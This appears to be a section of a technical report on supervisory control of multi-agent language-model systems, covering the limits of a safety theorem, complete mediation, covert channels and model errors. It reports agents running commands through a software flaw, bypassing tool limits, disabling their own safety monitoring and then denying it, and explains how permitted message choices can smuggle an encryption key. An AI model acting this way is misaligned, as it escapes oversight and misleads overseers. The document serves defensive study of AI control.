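
| Assumption | Example of a failure | What secures the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The net starts with an approval that no person gave | Care in writing the net |
| A2 | The interface treats a call that deletes the live database as one that deletes the test copy | The interface and the software that runs the net |
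| A3 | The list of forbidden markings omits a credential leak | Care in writing the net |
| A4, agents' actions | An agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line | A sandbox, and a trusted broker that alone holds the credentials |
| A4, outside events | An incident freezes releases, but the harness never records it and admits a release | Authenticated reports from the source of the event |

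The theorem transfers safety from the net to the real agents, but not nonblocking. A2 requires every real step to have a counterpart in the net, but it does not require every step in the net to be possible in reality. For example, a task in the net may be able to finish once a reviewer approves it, even though the only reviewer has left the company. The real agents then wait indefinitely, although the supervisor is nonblocking in the net.

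A2 also restricts timing. The harness must process calls and events one at a time, even when several agents propose calls at once, and no outside event may come between an admitted call's effect and its entry in the net. Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026) set similar requirements in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* for a gate they call a symbolic guard. The guard must check an action and update its record against the same version of the state, or check again if the version has changed. Before acting on an outside service, the system must also store a durable record of what it intends to do, so that it can recover from a crash without repeating the action. These are requirements for a future implementation, which their theorems do not cover.

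### Why outside events are harder to capture

Engineers can force all of an agent's calls through the harness by removing every other route. The sandbox has no open network connection, and the agent never holds the passwords its tools need. But a sandbox cannot ensure that the harness receives reports of events outside it.

Some outside events reach the harness directly. The harness makes the tool calls, so it receives their results. A person's approval must also go through the harness if the designers provide no other way to give it. Reports of any other event, such as an incident or a completed rollout, have to come from a source that may be slow or broken.

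The harness stops admitting calls when it observes an event that the net does not allow, but an unreported event cannot trigger this halt. A freeze reported an hour late cannot trigger it either, because the net still allows a freeze at that point. Gu and Zhu therefore require the report to arrive before the harness admits another action. For example, before each release, the harness can check the incident service for a freeze in force.

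Querying the incident service adds a delay, and the harness must refuse the release if the service doesn't respond, so an outage of that service stops all releases. A freeze could also begin just after the response. The deployment service could prevent a release in that case by publishing only if the freeze status has not changed since the harness read it, but the designers then have to trust the deployment service as well.

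### Complete mediation in practice

In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents that show how hard complete mediation can be to maintain. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on data or limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic reports that the real-world impact was minimal.

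An agent can take an action that the harness does not check even while using its tools. The harness may record a web request as reading a page when the request submits a form or runs a command on the receiving server. The harness has then checked the request but not the action that matters, and the transfer theorem no longer applies. To restore the guarantee, the designers would have to treat every request to an unfamiliar site as potentially consequential, which would slow ordinary browsing. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed the risk from its internal evaluations by cutting off live web access. Those evaluations can therefore no longer include tasks on the live web.

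OpenAI's cases concern the sensors. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company's agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

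The motive makes no difference to the theorem. If an agent can switch off a source of events, the harness may treat the lack of events as evidence that nothing has happened. The denial also shows that an agent's own account cannot replace a sensor. Designers can keep the monitors, the net and the supervisor where the agents' credentials cannot change them, and require a person's approval for any change to monitoring. But coding agents routinely maintain such systems, so these restrictions would interrupt some legitimate jobs.

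Sandboxes also depend on correct configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a search through transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's sandbox tooling, the search found no case of a model breaking out to reach external resources. It did find that models had made use of configuration mistakes, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic has since added a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can miss attempts, so it makes a breach of A4 less likely but doesn't rule one out.

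These disclosures show that mediation fails even at companies with strong reasons to maintain it. The failure rate is unknown because none of them gives the number of runs in which mediation held.

### Calls that depend on their arguments

Even with complete mediation, a finite set of events may leave out what makes an action harmful, such as an email's recipient or attachment. Designers can split "send email" into more specific events, but with 20 classes of recipient, five of content and four of attachment, one event becomes 400. Gu and Zhu note that a net expanded in this way can be exponentially larger than the compact version, and that its set of reachable markings can be exponentially larger again.

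The designers could instead keep a single event for sending email and assume that any email might leak secrets. Once an agent has read a secret file, the supervisor would have to refuse every email, even a reply about lunch. This is safe, but an agent that needs both the file and email may be unable to finish its work.

The validator can check arguments without adding events. It works well for exact checks, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list, although someone has to maintain the list. It will make mistakes when it has to judge meaning. Some attacks that ContrAgent missed used entirely legitimate argument values.

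Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can be enough, because the facts it needs become available at different times. A system can compare a plan with company policy before it observes the world. It can check the state of the world only after observing it, and a robot's movements only while the robot is moving. They propose a separate layer of checks for each stage. If the layers' guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold together with probability at least

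p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

however their failures are related. Three layers that are each 95% reliable therefore guarantee only 85% overall. By the same reasoning, if safety depends on both a proven gate and a validator that is right 95% of the time, the combination cannot be more than 95% reliable.

A whole system can have yes-or-no guarantees about the order and number of actions even though language models are random. Gu and Zhu's theorem covers every possible sequence of proposals, so it doesn't matter how the model chooses among them. Bensalem and colleagues also claim that this randomness makes yes-or-no guarantees ill-defined for a whole system, which is too broad for rules of this kind. The remaining uncertainty is whether the four assumptions hold and whether the validator is right.

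### Messages whose meaning drifts

Messages between language-model agents are ordinary text, so a receiving program can't rely on a fixed format. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the meaning of messages can also drift over several rounds without an obvious error at any one step. For example, a reviewer might write that a draft is fine apart from the figures. The writer tells an orchestrator that the reviewer is happy, and the orchestrator publishes the draft with the wrong figures. An event model that records this exchange as three "send message" events doesn't capture the error.

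Agents can also send messages meant to mislead. Bensalem and colleagues describe attacks in which other agents' messages corrupt an agent's reasoning, although no single instruction is openly malicious. In one kind of attack, several agents supply pieces of factual information that together lead the victim to a false belief.

*Typed messages* restrict agents' messages to a fixed set of forms. If the reviewer has to choose between *approve* and *request changes*, and the message includes the draft's digital fingerprint, the writer cannot turn a qualified opinion into an approval. The difficulty is giving each type an exact meaning.

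Nasiri and colleagues do this for one simple kind of communication. Each agent starts with one secret, and when two agents call each other, they exchange all the secrets they know. A rule may permit a call between agents a and b only if a does not yet know b's secret. This guard allows their first call and refuses a second. The design also includes types for ordinary messages and announcements, but the researchers do not define them formally. To do so, someone would have to specify, for every kind of message a team needs, a language for the content, rules about who receives and observes the message, a policy on truth and ambiguity, and exact conditions and effects.

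Until then, when a high-impact action has no formal meaning, their design sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer can authorise a new typed action or a change to the rules, but the action must still pass the guard.

Strict types would also prevent an agent from reporting a problem the designers did not foresee. A free-text field would solve this, provided the supervisor ignores the text and acts only on the typed fields. The text could still mislead another agent, but it could not create an approval. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that traces each instruction between agents back to a verified person, though they leave its design to future work. This layer could establish who authorised an instruction, but not whether the claims in a message are true.

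### Tools and agents that appear during a run

Engineers fix the event set when they compute a supervisor, but an agent may later install a tool, write a script or find a new service. Gu and Zhu's harness blocks any call that its interface can't match to a transition, so agents can't use a new tool until someone adds it to the net and repeats the synthesis. Adding a new agent in a known role is easier because a relabelled supervisor already covers it.

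Designers can avoid some of this work with a coarse event such as *use unlisted tool*, which always needs a person's approval. Agents can then try new tools immediately, but the reviewer must judge an action the model does not describe. Reviewers may approve too readily, as most of the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command.

Outside events that the net does not allow are more disruptive because they make the harness stop admitting any calls. If 100 agents share a harness and each encounters such an event once in 1,000 hours on average, the whole team stops about every ten hours. Separate harnesses would limit each halt to a few agents, but only if the designers have shown that an error in one harness's record can't make another group's actions unsafe.

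A tool's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. If a payment provider alters its refund tool so that a refund also closes the customer's account, the call still matches the old transition and nothing triggers a halt. Designers can guard against this by pinning the version of each tool and treating every update as a new tool, but then each update, including an urgent security fix, has to wait for a review.

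### Harm made of permitted actions

Actions that are permissible individually can together cause harm. If each agent may copy up to 100 customer records per day, a team of 20 can obey the limit and still copy 2,000 in a day. A shared budget solves this exactly, because a single monitor place can hold 100 marks for the whole team. But one agent may use up the budget before the others have finished.

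Budgets are less effective against hidden communication. An agent that can choose among eight permitted messages can convey three bits with each choice, whatever the messages are supposed to mean. 86 messages could therefore carry a 256-bit encryption key. If the supervisor left only two choices each time, the agent would need 256 messages. Designers can limit these leaks by allowing fewer messages or less choice, but both conflict with maximal permissiveness.

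Agents may also coordinate without exchanging messages. For example, two competing shops may use agents that set prices and can read each other's public prices. Each agent learns that when it raises its price, the other follows, and both prices climb. An increase in both shops' costs could produce the same sequence of price rises. If the designers want to forbid the first case and permit the second, they cannot express the rule as a language of price events, because both cases produce the same string. Even a supervisor that observed every price event could not distinguish them.

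The designers could add events for changes in cost, but they would need a trustworthy source for those events. They could also limit how often prices may rise, though this would block some justified increases. Otherwise, auditors have to examine the pattern afterwards, which Manheim and Homewood would class as oversight rather than control.

### Who writes the model and the rules

A1 and A3 depend on whoever writes the net, because the net must record every operational fact that matters to safety. There may be no single person who knows all these facts. A tool's provider knows how a call can fail, the security team knows which outcomes are unacceptable, and the people who use the agents know when a task is complete.

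Language models can produce first drafts from documents these people have already written. Lim and colleagues had an expert check the factory rules that a model helped translate, and the available error rates suggest such checks are necessary. Bensalem and colleagues report that ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents, had a recall of 90.1%, so it missed about one rule in ten. If it had an independent 90.1% chance of finding each rule in a 24-rule policy, it would find all of them only about 8% of the time. The AgentSpec rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for household robots missed 29% of the hazards.

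Software can check that a draft is well formed, but not that it expresses what the company wants. In Bollig and colleagues' test, for example, some of GPT-4.1's valid plans gave the wrong answer. A second language model could review the draft, but it may share the first one's blind spots. Bensalem and colleagues note that leading models are trained on much of the same data.

Reviewers find omissions harder to spot than mistakes because an omission leaves no text to question. Designers can look for missing events by replaying logs of past runs through the net. If the net can't reproduce a run, it lacks something that happened in that run. This check can't find events that have never occurred or that nobody recorded.

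### How much error a supervisor tolerates

Designers can also ask which errors in the plant model would make a particular supervisor unsafe. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) represents an error as a set of extra transitions, called a *deviation*. The supervisor is robust to a deviation if the supervised plant still obeys the safety rule with the extra transitions added. The supervisor's robustness is the collection of the largest deviations it tolerates.

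Testing every possible deviation is impractical. In one example from Shih and colleagues, a machine feeds a one-slot buffer, much like the writer and its queue. The plant has six states, three events and seven transitions. This allows 6 × 3 × 6 − 7 = 101 possible extra transitions and 2¹⁰¹ deviations, most of which make no physical sense. The researchers therefore ask a language model to list realistic faults, then use ordinary software to test every combination of them.

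For the machine and buffer, GPT-5.2 listed 18 extra transitions, and the supervisor tolerated 15 of them together. It did not tolerate a failed unloading, in which the event *out* occurs but the part stays in the buffer. The supervisor then treats the buffer as empty and lets another part in, which overfills it.

The same fault could affect the writer and reviewer if the reviewer takes a copy of a draft and the original stays in the queue. Engineers could add this possibility to the plant model and compute a new supervisor. But if the harness can't distinguish a successful removal from a failed one, a safe supervisor must stop the writer after its first draft. If the queue reported that the slot was empty, the supervisor could let the writer continue.

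Shih and colleagues also analysed the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, some of them fatal. The control system in their model tolerated an operator pressing *enter* repeatedly, but not selecting electron therapy by mistake. They linked this weakness to the flaw behind the real accidents. Their third example was a protocol for sending messages over unreliable channels.

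They checked by hand which extra transitions on the language models' lists were physically feasible. The last column below combines the two models' feasible transitions, with any that appear on both lists counted once.

| System | GPT-5.2: listed | Feasible | Claude Sonnet 4.5: listed | Feasible | Feasible, either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and buffer | 18 | 16 (89%) | 26 | 14 (54%) | 17 |
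| Therac-25 | 9 | 6 (67%) | 21 | 8 (38%) | 9 |
| Message protocol | 16 | 10 (63%) | 168 | 60 (36%) | 65 |

Shih and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5.2's lists were shorter and more accurate. For safety, omissions matter more, because the result covers only the faults on the list. On the message protocol, GPT-5.2 missed at least 55 of the 65 feasible transitions. Claude missed at least five, but the software tests every subset of a list and could not finish Claude's within 24 hours. The software also ran out of time on the machine and buffer, where Claude's list of 26 has about 67 million subsets. A faster algorithm would let designers combine lists from several models.

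Bensalem and colleagues propose *robust contracts*, in which a small violation of an assumption would weaken the guarantee at most proportionately. This requires a way to measure how far actual behaviour is from expected behaviour. Such measures exist for quantities like time and speed, but not yet for the meaning of plans and messages. A supervisor's guarantee does not weaken gradually, since one missing transition can break it.

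### Proofs of the harness code

Language models can also write proofs that software matches its specification, as they did for the small agent framework that Moon and Varshney verified. Similar proofs could support A2 by showing that the harness checks and updates the net correctly, even when several agents propose calls at once. They could also show that the interface follows its written rules for matching calls to transitions. But they can't show that a call on another company's server does what those rules assume, that the forbidden markings include every serious harm, or that a job still costs at most $30. People who know the deployment have to check these things, and recheck them when a tool, price or policy changes.
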